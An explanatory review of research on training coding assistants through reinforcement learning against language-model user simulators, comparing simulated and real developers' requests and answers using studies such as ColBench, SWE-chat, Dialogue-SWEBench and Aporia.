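# Do coding assistants trained with simulated developers work better with real programmers?

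## How coding assistants are trained with simulated developers

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and changes program code for a person who describes what the code should do. The description is rarely complete. A programmer who asks for a function that calculates late fees may have a grace period, a price list and a maximum in mind and mention none of them. The assistant has to discover these details by asking clarifying questions before or during the work, or by showing a draft and seeing how the programmer responds. Several research groups now train this skill directly by having the assistant talk with a second language model that plays the programmer, and rewarding the assistant if the code works at the end of the conversation.

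The second model is a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an assistant. A simulated developer is a user simulator that plays a programmer asking for code. Training with one helps programmers only if the assistant's improvements transfer, meaning that they persist when it works with real programmers.

Researchers use simulators because reinforcement learning, the training method, works by trial and error and needs a great many practice conversations. Simulators supply these without needing a person for each one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea to early work on dialogue systems. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) lists as ancestors the agenda-based simulators of 2007, which worked through a list of things the user still had to say. *SWE-Together* (2026) points out that in many multi-turn coding benchmarks,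 the assistant opens files, runs commands and reads test output, but the user's request never changes. With a simulated developer, the assistant can also ask the user questions.

### The training loop

Training uses programming tasks whose answers the researchers already have. Each task includes a short, vague request, a hidden specification (the full requirements or the reference code), and hidden unit tests, which run the final code on chosen inputs and check its outputs. The assistant receives only the request, while the simulator receives both the request and the specification. The two exchange messages until the assistant submits its code or runs out of rounds. A program then runs the tests and converts the result into a terminal reward, a single training score given only at the end of the conversation. A learning algorithm adjusts the assistant, but usually not the simulator, to make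 the messages in high-scoring conversations more probable.

A common algorithm for the last step is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It runs several conversations on the same task and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of five conversations ends in working code and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful conversation gets a weight of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all five fail, every weight is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the task.

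The training loop varies between studies. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a language model to remove some of the information from real GitHub issues, which are written bug reports and requests for software projects. It then trains an assistant to ask about what is missing, and rewards the qualities of the question instead of testing finished code. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, keep the tests but subtract a penalty for the effort required of the user. Half of the penalty depends on the number of user turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's messages and 10% on the length of the user's. The total penalty is capped at 0.01, which is very small compared with the reward of 1 for passing every test.

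### ColBench's backend task

The clearest example is ColBench, which Yifei Zhou and colleagues published in March 2025. It covers web-page design and backend programming, but only the backend part has hidden unit tests. In that part, the assistant has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines. It starts with a rough description and the function's signature (its name and inputs), and has at most 10 rounds of conversation with a simulated developer that has the reference code in its prompt. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the simulated developer's instructions, which are to answer in two sentences, use only the hidden information, and otherwise say that it does not know. The reward is 1 if the code passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

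Here is an invented task in that format. The request reads: "Write a function `late_fee(days_late, is_member)` that returns the late fee for a library loan." The simulator also has this reference code, with amounts in cents:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    rate = 10 if is_member else 25
    return min((days_late - 3) * rate, 500)
```

The assistant asks whether there is a grace period, and the simulated developer replies that the first three days do not count toward the fee. The assistant asks about the daily rates, and the developer replies that members pay 10 cents and everyone else pays 25. The assistant then asks whether a damaged book costs extra. The reference code has nothing about damage, so the developer answers that it does not know. The assistant now submits a function with the right grace period and rates but without the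 500-cent maximum.

The code passes the eight hidden tests, out of ten, that use loans with a fee of 500 cents or less. In the ninth test, a non-member is 30 days late, and the code returns 675 where the reference returns 500. In the tenth, a member is 60 days late, and the code returns 570 where the reference again returns 500. Although the code passes 80% of the tests, its terminal reward is 0. If the assistant had also asked "Is there a maximum?", the reward would very likely have been 1. Under the scoring rule of Zeng and colleagues, which counts the share of tests passed, the same conversation would earn between 0.79 and 0.80.

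Because the reward is either 0 or 1, an assistant that asks two good questions but fails to ask a necessary third gets 0, the same as one that asks nothing and submits nonsense. An assistant that guesses all the rules without asking any questions gets 1, because the tests check only the code.

### The user as the environment

Zhou and colleagues describe the set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step with an incomplete view of its situation. An episode is one conversation about one task. At its start the environment draws a pair (o₁, c), where o₁ is the request that the assistant reads and c is the hidden information, here the reference code. The hidden information c stays fixed for the whole episode, an assumption that real programmers may well break. In round t the assistant has the conversation so far, oₜ,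 and its policy π (its rule for choosing what to write) produces a message aₜ. The next observation then follows from

oₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | oₜ, aₜ, c),

where T is the transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each thing that could happen next. The reward is zero in every round except the last. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

In a program that learns to play chess, the rules and the opponent's moves make up T. In ColBench, only the user's reply comes between two of the assistant's messages. So oₜ₊₁ is the old conversation plus the assistant's message and the user's reply, and the user is the transition function. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user this way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict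 textual environments, likewise treats a user's reply as a kind of next state, alongside a web page or terminal output.

Changing the simulated user changes the assistant's environment, even if the task, the tests and the assistant stay the same. Xie and colleagues measured how much this can affect scores. With ColBench's default simulator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 44.6% of the hidden tests. They then ran an automatic search for a persona, a set of behavioral instructions for the simulator, that would make the assistant fail more often while leaving the task solvable. With the persona they found, GPT-5.4 passed 27.2% on tasks not used in the search. The share of tasks on which it wrote fully correct code at least once in three attempts fell from 32% to 12%. Because they chose the persona to make the assistant fail, the drop is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do with the average programmer.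 It does show that a ColBench score depends on the simulated developer as well as the assistant.

### Giving credit to single messages

When there is only one reward for up to ten rounds, a learning algorithm has trouble determining which message earned it. Zhou and colleagues designed their training method, SWEET-RL, to reduce this credit assignment problem. The method uses a second model with access to the reference solution, which is available during training but withheld from the assistant.

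That second model is a critic, which scores each message given the conversation so far and the hidden information. Write A(oₜ, aₜ, c) for the score. The critic learns from pairs of conversations on the same task, one of which (marked +) ended with a higher reward than the other (marked −). Leaving out a scaling constant, its training minimizes

−log σ( Σₜ A(oₜ⁺, aₜ⁺, c) − Σₜ A(oₜ⁻, aₜ⁻, c) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the message scores of the better conversation add up to more than those of the worse one. No one has to label single messages. The critic works out from many such pairs which kinds of message tend to belong to success, and the reference code in its input makes this much easier. In the library example, it could rate "Is there a maximum?" highly because the reference contains a maximum.

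In the second stage, the assistant writes several candidate messages for the same point in a conversation, and the critic ranks them. The assistant then trains on pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked candidates with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred message more probable relative to the rejected one. This training proceeds turn by turn, and the assistant's input never includes c. The critic is not needed after training.

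SWEET-RL raised the task success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 22.4% to 40.4%. That matched GPT-4o, then a much stronger model, and was 6 percentage points above the other multi-turn training algorithms in the comparison. Later models have long since overtaken both, but the result showed that a small model could learn a good deal from a simulated developer. The reported evaluation also used simulators, so the 18-point gain was measured in conversations with a language model that had access to the reference code.

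*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B assistant on ColBench using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated developer. At the start of training, 31.3% of the groups of conversations had identical outcomes, so the assistant learned nothing from them. *InfoPO* addresses this without a critic. It compares how probable the assistant's next message is given the user's reply with how probable it would be if a placeholder replaced that reply. The larger the difference, the more credit goes to the message that prompted the reply. Success on ColBench rose from 14.0% to 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best competing training method and 40.3% for GPT-4.1 without this training.

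Assistants trained with simulated developers can learn to draft code first rather than ask questions. Kong and colleagues saw conversations grow longer early in training, but Zeng and colleagues' assistant rarely asked questions on a different set of Python tasks. It could ask, show a draft, or commit to its last draft, and after training only 2.9% of its actions on coding were questions. It had learned to show code and repair it after the simulator's feedback. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed function signature in each request, which leaves only a few behaviors to infer. When they added a bonus that kept questions frequent, the score went down. Drafting first makes sense with a simulator that never tires and a penalty of less than 0.01 for each extra round, but it may not suit a programmer who has to read the drafts.

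### Two ways to build a simulator

All the simulated developers described so far are role-played simulators, meaning their makers instructed a general language model to act as a user. The instructions can be quite detailed. *CollabLLM* (2025), for instance, tells the model to make vague demands early on and occasionally misspell words. The method is cheap and needs no human data, which largely explains why it is the usual choice.

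A fine-tuned simulator has had further training on messages that real users wrote. Suh and colleagues trained one on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, to produce the user's side of each conversation. Their argument for this extra training is based on the transition function. A role-playing model tends to be cooperative, orderly and predictable, so an assistant that trains against it meets only a narrow range of conversations. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant that has never met such behavior has had no chance to learn how to respond.

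### Three claims about improvement

"The assistant improved" can mean several things here, and it helps to write them out. Let π be the assistant before training and π′ the assistant after it, and let J(π, U) be the expected result when the assistant π works with the user U. Three claims are then possible:

- The assistant improves with its training simulator S: J(π′, S) > J(π, S).
- The assistant improves with other simulators S′: J(π′, S′) > J(π, S′).
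- The assistant improves with people H: J(π′, H) > J(π, H).

Training optimizes only J(π, S), so testing the claim about the training simulator does little more than check that the algorithm worked. The other two claims do not follow from that claim, because an assistant can raise its score by adapting to one simulator's habits, and what it learns may not help elsewhere.

Suh and colleagues measured all three in one experiment. They trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulators. They used language models as judges to supply the reward, which they report on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they had 283 people compare the results.

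| Evaluated with | Before training | Trained with a role-played simulator | Trained with a fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-played simulator (judges' score) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The fine-tuned simulator (judges' score) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (choices won against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played simulator brought a gain of 20 points with that same simulator and 12 points with the fine-tuned one. The study detected no gain with people, where the result was 50.6% (confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%) and 50% would mean no difference. So a clear improvement with a simulator that wasn't used in training did not guarantee an improvement with people. However, the people in this study were working on blog posts, stories and personal statements, and the reward came from judges rather than tests. The experiment supports treating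 improvement with simulators and improvement with people as separate claims, but it does not measure how large the gap is for code.

For code, the evidence is strongest for the claim about simulators used in training, which SWEET-RL and *InfoPO* both support. There is less evidence about other simulators. Kong and colleagues tried two replacements for the simulated developer at test time. The average of their two ColBench measures (share of tests passed and share of tasks solved) was 0.480 with the original, 0.483 with a rewritten prompt and 0.502 with GPT-4.1 in the role. This is somewhat reassuring, but both replacements were meant to be more reliable than the original, and they did not test the untrained assistant with either one, so it is unknown how much training improved the results with them. Neither of the 2026 training studies provides evidence about real programmers. Kong and colleagues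 state that all their experiments took place in simulated environments, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

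## Comparing how simulated and real developers state a task

A training conversation starts with a request from a simulated developer, usually a language model that has already seen the finished code or the full requirements. A real programmer has normally seen neither. If their requests are different in kind, the assistant trains on requests that real programmers don't make.

Checking whether simulated developers state tasks as real ones do requires two comparisons. For the first, evaluators collect the opening messages of a few hundred real sessions and have the simulator write an opening for the same piece of work in each. They then compare the real and simulated openings for length, the kind of help requested, and what the developer expects the assistant to find out by itself. The second comparison measures how quickly developers state their requirements. Evaluators list the n requirements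 that the final code had to meet and count how many the developer has stated by the t-th message, m(t). The simulator's curve of m(t)/n should resemble that of real developers.

The three requirements in the library example are the grace period, the rates and the maximum. m/n was 0 after the opening and rose to two thirds because the assistant asked two good questions. A real developer might have stated all three requirements in the opening, or might have remembered the maximum only after seeing a fee of 675 cents.

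### Where simulated requests come from

There are four main ways to make a simulated request, and many benchmarks combine them. ColBench starts from a finished function and gives the assistant a rough description of it. Other projects rewrite a precise GitHub issue as a vague one. Some release a long list of requirements in pieces. *SWE-WhatIf* distinguishes simulators that reveal requirements when the assistant asks from those that reveal them one at a time, such as the simulator in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026). A persona can also change the manner of the request by making the simulated developer hurried or fussy.

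Apart from personas, all of these methods start with a complete answer and withhold part of it, so the simulator has whatever information the request leaves out. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how real developers' conversations rely on code, error logs and documentation, and on unspoken expectations about style and architecture. So some of the missing information is in a file, and some of it the developer would notice only when the assistant got it wrong. Wang and colleagues also complained that there was very little open data on such conversations, though two large collections now provide some.

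### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs conversations with coding agents (assistants that can read files, edit them and run commands). The tool stores each log on a separate branch of the developer's code repository and links it to a commit, a saved set of changes. The researchers' program searches GitHub for public repositories with such logs and downloads them. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users and 707 repositories, up from the 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts reported in an earlier abstract.

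These users are early adopters of a new tool who chose to log and publish their work. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and about 69% of the data involves a single agent, Claude Code. The data includes no private company code. Many sessions that came to nothing are probably missing too, because a log reaches the repository only if the developer commits something. The comparison therefore probably misses some of the most useful requests, those the agent misunderstood so badly that the developer gave up.

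Language models also made the labels. Baumann and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to label the purpose of each prompt, and it agreed with their own final labels on 76 of 100 test prompts. Two human annotators working separately agreed with each other about as often (75.6%), so some of the disagreement comes from overlapping categories. The model also saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation. A message like "do the same for the other one" has no clear purpose on its own, which helps explain why "other" is the largest category, at 31.5%.

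Among the specific purposes, understanding existing code or behavior was the most common, at 18.2% of prompts. Version control, such as committing and merging changes, made up 12.6%, and creating new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. One label in four is in doubt, so the exact order could easily change. It is much safer to conclude that only a minority of these developers' prompts ask for new code, which is the job in every ColBench task. These are shares of prompts, not sessions, and a session that begins with a request for new code may later include many other kinds of prompts.

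Baumann and colleagues also assigned a persona to each session. An expert nitpicker has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent carries it out. A vague requester gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. A mind changer redirects the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common persona, even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. They accounted for 36.7% of those sessions. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the rest.

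The persona labels are less reliable than the purpose labels. GPT-5.4, which assigned them, matched the human labels 69% of the time, and its instructions affect how the personas rank. It was told to prefer "expert nitpicker" over "other" whenever the user makes specific technical demands, and to label users who write mostly short commands or confirmations as vague requesters. But short messages can be precise. *SWE-INTERACT*, whose simulator draws on thousands of SWE-chat messages, describes the typical expert nitpicker as a senior developer who writes briefly, casually and directly. A designer who copied the persona shares into a simulator would also copy the labels' confusion of short messages with vague ones.

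The same person also varies from task to task. On average, a user's most frequent persona accounted for only 74.5% of that user's sessions. A simulator that draws a new persona for each session is therefore closer to the data than one that gives each simulated developer a fixed persona.

### How requirements emerge

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing when requirements appear than SWE-chat, whose labels describe what prompts are for. It covers 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, assistants built into a code editor. The developers had saved their chats as files with a tool called SpecStory and committed those files to public repositories. GPT-5 mini gave each message one or more of 20 labels. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.80 out of 1 on a set of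 400 messages labelled by humans.

Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something that did not yet exist in code, while 24.8% asked the assistant to adjust or refine existing code. Another 7.2% redirected the assistant when its code ran but was not what the developer meant. Tang and colleagues call this progressive specification, in which developers state part of what they want, look at the result, and state more. On the curve above, m(t)/n keeps rising after the opening, often in response to a draft rather than a question. Some of the later requirements are also new, because the developer's goal or the surrounding software has changed.

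Most simulators misrepresent how opening messages differ from later ones. Real developers' openings averaged 1,003 characters, against 499 for later messages. They supplied background information more often (11.8% against 7.8%) and set rules for the assistant's behavior slightly more often (7.5% against 5.9%). Requests for new code were also more common in openings, but appeared in only 15.9% of them. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer, while 9% had more than 1,000, often because the developer had pasted in an error log. A simulator that always writes two tidy sentences would produce neither the very short messages nor the very long ones.

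The finding that developers specify tasks progressively is based on messages, most of which come from long sessions. The median session had three messages, and 58% of sessions had no more than three. In these short sessions, 12.8% of messages asked for new code, compared with 4.7% in longer ones. A simulated developer who makes one request and adds a detail or two is therefore plausible.

A short session is often part of a longer job, though. Tang and colleagues paired the last message of each session with the first message of the next one in the same repository. Every type of message was more likely than usual to follow a message of the same type. They interpret this to mean that developers start a new chat to clear the accumulated conversation and continue the same task. The first message of a session may therefore come in the middle of the work, whereas a simulated developer always starts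 at the beginning.

This sample has limits similar to SWE-chat's. The developers published their chats, 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, and the sessions date from September 2024 to March 2026, so many involve assistants that newer ones have since replaced. Tang and colleagues also left out command-line agents such as Claude Code, which supply most of SWE-chat. Even so, 19.2% of messages in Tang and colleagues' data sought information or advice rather than code, close to SWE-chat's 18.2%, although the studies define these categories differently.

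### Precise issues rewritten as vague ones

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, built a benchmark around deliberately vague requests. They began with the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of GitHub issues from Python projects with tests for each fix. A language model turned each issue's title into a short question for a programming partner, then compared the question with the full issue and removed details that the user could supply later. King and Flanigan reviewed every opening question by hand and edited 13% of them. During the conversation, the simulated developer had the full issue and instructions to type as little as possible and reveal only what the assistant asked about.

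The missing details do matter. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68% when the simulated developer answered and 40% when every message got the reply that the user was unavailable. Without answers, three other models solved 10 to 14 percentage points fewer. Even so, a vague opening plus the repository was often enough. One opening asked for support for DISTINCT, an option that ignores duplicate values, in two functions of the Django web framework. The assistant found a related function that already had the option and followed the same pattern without needing to ask anything.

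King and Flanigan had human annotators check the simulator's quality, and they found no faults in 97.5% of 120 conversations. A fault meant contradicting the issue, straying from the goal or claiming an impossible ability, such as running code. This is good evidence that the simulator follows its hidden specification, but it doesn't show that the messages resemble those of real programmers, because the annotators did not compare the two.

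The design differs from real sessions in several ways. The instructions make the assistant a maintainer of the project and the user an outsider with no access to the code, whereas the developers in SWE-chat and in Tang and colleagues' data could open and edit the repositories they were working in. The model that wrote the openings was told to avoid "why" questions where possible, and the hand edits turned open-ended questions into problems to fix. Both steps filter out the most common specific kind of request in SWE-chat. The five personas, which include a cautious user, a perfectionist and an impatient user, were written by hand, and the benchmark assigns them at random.

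### Personas drawn from usage data

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) based the personas in *SWE-JOURNEY* on sessions from SWE-chat. A language model described how the user behaved in each session, and the researchers organized the descriptions into five dimensions: expertise, preferred level of detail, control over the assistant, stability of goals and way of checking results. They divided the sessions by expertise into four groups (non-coders, product managers, new developers and software architects) and gave each persona the traits that were most overrepresented in its group. The simulated user works through a synthetic task with about 20 subtasks and reveals the requirements step by step. It can inspect the repository and run tests on the assistant's work.

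The results varied enormously with the persona. Averaged over thirteen models, the share of tests for new functionality that passed at the end of the session was:

| Simulated user | Tests passed | Sessions behind the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Software architect | 78.5% | 589 |
| New developer | 35.6% | 1,146 |
| Product manager | 30.5% | 530 |
| Non-coder | 23.0% | 27 |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row. Deng and colleagues also gave eleven of the models all the requirements at once. Each did worse than with the architect but better than with any of the other three users. Conversation can evidently produce better or worse results than a full written specification, depending on the user.

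The 55-point gap does not isolate the effect of wording, because the architect and the non-coder differ in four ways at once, including how carefully they check the code. Deng and colleagues say that the comparison cannot separate these effects. The simulated architect checks systematically and can run the tests for each subtask, which a real architect could not do before those tests were written.

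The non-coder persona is also harder to work with than the non-coders in the data. Stable goals were 3.5 times as common in the 27 non-coder sessions as in the data overall, and changes of direction were slightly rarer than average. But Deng and colleagues gave this persona a changing goal, partly to distinguish it from the product manager and to test assistants on a less cooperative user. They say the personas are not meant to reproduce real frequencies.

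Weighting the four rows by number of sessions raises their average only from 41.9% to 45.3%. The bigger uncertainty is whether each simulated user behaves like the people in its group, because Deng and colleagues chose traits for being distinctive rather than typical.

### One piece of work, two openings

One real message in Tang and colleagues' data reads, "I added a course_name field on the backend; update the frontend accordingly." Tang and colleagues don't say where in the session it appeared, but it could be an opening. An invented opening for the same work, following King and Flanigan's instructions, might read, "Can you help me show the course name in the app?"

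Both messages are short and incomplete, but they leave out different things. The real developer names the field, says where it is and reports that half of the job is done, leaving the assistant to work out from the code which screens need changing. The simulated developer withholds the field's name and even its existence, but would disclose them if asked. "Does the backend already store the course name?" is therefore a good question for the simulated developer, but asking the real one would show that the assistant had not read the message.

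King and Flanigan's own examples include a similar loss. One simulated developer opens by asking for help with the `real_apps` argument of a Django function. It mentions the reason for the task only after the assistant asks a question. An earlier change, number 14760, had already made every caller pass a set (a collection without duplicates), so the function could now rely on receiving one. An assistant that knew of that change from the start could have looked it up.

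The other differences are easier to see side by side. The quotations are from Tang and colleagues, and the right-hand column describes *Dialogue-SWEBench*.

| Difference | A real developer's message | The simulated opening |
|---|---|---|
| Context left in files | "read architecture.md for context then fully implement" | The context is in the hidden issue, and the assistant has to ask for it |
| Reference to earlier work | "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" | The rewriting tends to remove it as a detail |
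| Constraint on method | "only analyze; do not modify the code" | Any constraint stays in the hidden issue |
| Request that is not for code | "How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?" | Every opening leads to a code change |

The last kind of request includes more than questions. In Tang and colleagues' data, developers told the assistant to operate development tools in 10.5% of messages, for example to start a server or install a package, and asked for documents such as plans and progress notes in 6.9%. Some of those documents became context for later sessions. A developer who writes "read architecture.md" may be referring to a specification that an assistant wrote earlier and that may be incomplete.

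### Is a clean specification worth the price?

There is a strong case for the simulated version, because tests can score code reliably only if the task has a definite right answer, and many real requests do not have one. King and Flanigan cite the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, in which annotators judged 76% of the original issues at least somewhat underspecified and 39% too vague to determine what a successful solution would look like. On such tasks, an assistant could make a sensible choice and still fail the hidden tests, and training would then penalise that choice. Even Deng and colleagues, who generated their tasks automatically, had to rewrite 8.2% of the subtasks because the requirements were unclear.

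This is a good argument for having a precise specification behind the tests, but a much weaker one for the way simulators phrase their requests. SWE-bench Verified keeps the issues that people had written clearly, and *Dialogue-SWEBench* then makes those issues vague by rule. Naturally vague issues are thus replaced by artificially vague ones, which always have a clear answer in the simulator's prompt. The tests would work just as well if the opening request pointed to a file in the repository or mentioned last week's commit, as long as the final code still had to meet the same requirements.

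A benchmark can score code reliably without reliably estimating how well an assistant will serve programmers, as the spread of *SWE-JOURNEY* scores on identical tests shows.

Stylized requests probably do more harm in training than in evaluation. When researchers use them to compare two assistants, both assistants face the same distortion. An assistant trained on them can learn from the distortion, for instance that it has to ask the user for any missing information. That is nearly always true in ColBench, which has no repository to read, but asking is a bad habit when a developer has left the answer in `architecture.md`. None of these studies trained one assistant on each kind of opening request and compared the two, so the size of this effect is unknown.

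The defence does not apply to requests to explain code. These requests usually end without a code change, so hidden unit tests have nothing to run on, even when the specification is clean.

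## Comparing how they answer clarifying questions

The simulated developer in ColBench always replies to a clarifying question immediately and in two sentences, either answering from the reference code or saying it does not know. A real programmer may ignore the question, answer a different one, leave the choice to the assistant, or realize they had never thought about it. An assistant that learns when to ask from the simulated developer may therefore misjudge when to ask a real one.

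### The simulator's answering rules

Other projects use variations on ColBench's rules. Zeng and colleagues give their simulated developer the full behavioral specification and tell it to answer the question asked, without pasting the specification or writing code. Kong and colleagues use a ColBench prompt in which the simulator politely asks for a more specific question when the assistant's is too vague. An assistant that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" therefore wastes a turn, though a real programmer might reply with the detail they had forgotten to mention.

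All of these rules assume that the hidden information c is fixed before the assistant asks, and that a good question uncovers part of it. So when the simulated developer in the library example says that it does not know whether damaged books cost extra, the assistant can conclude that the hidden tests do not check for damage, because the tests and the developer's answers come from the same reference code. The assistant can then ignore damage. A real programmer who gives the same reply could mean that a colleague knows the rule, or that they want to see the function running before deciding.

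"You decide" has a similar problem. A real programmer who says this will usually accept any sensible choice, so the reply answers the question. But a simulated developer can't leave the choice to the assistant if the hidden tests accept only one behavior.

Making simulated users less pleasant does not remove the assumption that they always have the answer. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated users who digress, lose patience or send half-finished messages. With these users, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ColBench's backend tasks fell from 50.3% to as low as 45.4%. But their general design still makes sure that the user conveys everything the task requires.

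### Programmers answering questions

Some tools asked programmers questions before coding assistants were trained with simulated developers. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which generates possible tests for a function and shows them to the programmer. The programmer confirms the tests that match what they want and rejects the others. In the library example, such a tool might ask whether `late_fee(30, False)` should return 675. A programmer who forgot to mention the 500-cent maximum could answer "no" to "Are there any other rules?" and still see at once that 675 is too much.

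*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) used a user study to examine how correctly Python developers judged AI-generated code with TiCoder's help, how long they took and how much mental effort they needed. ColBench's reward has a rough equivalent to the correctness measure, but doesn't account for developers' time or mental effort.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how programmers answer questions. The researchers built and tested Aporia, an extension for the VS Code editor. The programmer types in a goal, and Aporia proposes yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code. The programmer can answer, add a comment or dismiss the question. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and Aporia writes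 tests for each answer before it changes the code.

The participants were six professional software engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, in varying order. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks extended a small web application for managing conference papers. One was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to give administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both left many choices open, with no hidden specification to settle them.

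Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 16.7). Most of this difference reflects the design, since Aporia exists to ask questions and Claude Code asked them only occasionally. The total number of decisions is more informative because it includes those that participants volunteered. It was three times as high with Aporia, although the researchers had to use some judgment to divide the Claude Code conversations into decisions by hand.

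Nine of the fourteen programmers said that Aporia raised considerations they had not thought of. In those cases the programmer had no answer beforehand and came up with one on the spot. In the notation used for ColBench, the question added to c. This probably happens often in real design work, and a simulator with a finished reference solution cannot reproduce it.

Some participants also changed their minds while answering. One first assumed that administrators review all the papers, then decided that reviewers and administrators have separate roles. Another was about to reject a limit on the number of reviewers per paper, but agreed to it after Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. That answer depended on what the tool displayed beside the question, whereas a simulated developer with the reference code should give the same answer regardless.

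Other answers were poor. One participant admitted to clicking "yes" on some questions without thinking deeply. The same person added a rule that excluded reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, though the application stored no data about mentoring or funding. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called questions "too detailed" or "too obvious" at different times. Kasibatla and colleagues report these as individual cases, so the study shows that poor answers occur but not how often. An assistant would have trouble detecting poor answers, because a careless "yes" looks the same as a considered one.

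The study's best evidence of a benefit is about how well participants understood their code. After each task, participants described the rules they had implemented, without access to the code, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. On average, 4.7% of the described rules were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. Because the study compared two whole tools, the Decision Bank, which participants rated slightly more useful than the questions, may account for much of the difference. The tasks had no reference solution, so the study cannot show whether participants' answers were right or whether the resulting code would have passed someone else's tests.

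### What assistants gain from prepared answers

Two benchmarks measure how much answers to clarifying questions help a coding assistant and whether it asks when it should, but neither has programmers answer the questions.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified until important details were missing. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue and saying it did not have the information if the answer wasn't there. In the first experiment, the instructions required the assistant to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Every model did significantly better with answers than without them, but significantly worse than with the full issue.

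A second experiment made asking questions optional and mixed full issues with shortened ones. The assistant should have asked only about the shortened ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time when its instructions merely allowed questions, and 89% when they described questions as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at programming, never asked a question under any of the instructions. These models are old now, but the results distinguish noticing that an answer is needed from using one, two skills that a single success rate would combine.

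The gains would probably be smaller with real users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague issues written by people tend to include more code snippets, error messages and file references than the shortened ones, so the simulated user's answers had more to add. The simulated user could also tell the assistant which files to change, which many people who report a bug could not do. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the rest, though this gap is only suggestive because the issues in the two groups differ. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones, and say that its purpose was to supply information rather than to imitate people.

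The assistants also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions, some about details it could have found in the repository. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details the user did not know. Such a question uses one turn in the simulation, but a real programmer who has to explain where their own files are may stop answering.

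In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the need for questions harder to spot. They took 300 software and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and human annotators planted three to five gaps in each. The gaps were missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. Many become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

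The assistant asks its questions through a tool called `ask_human()`, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers them. The model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches one. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". If a question covers two gaps, the model answers only one, whereas a helpful colleague would answer both.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models, which solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information in advance. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask clarifying questions, they solved between 4% and 24%. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions on average, but only about a quarter were relevant.

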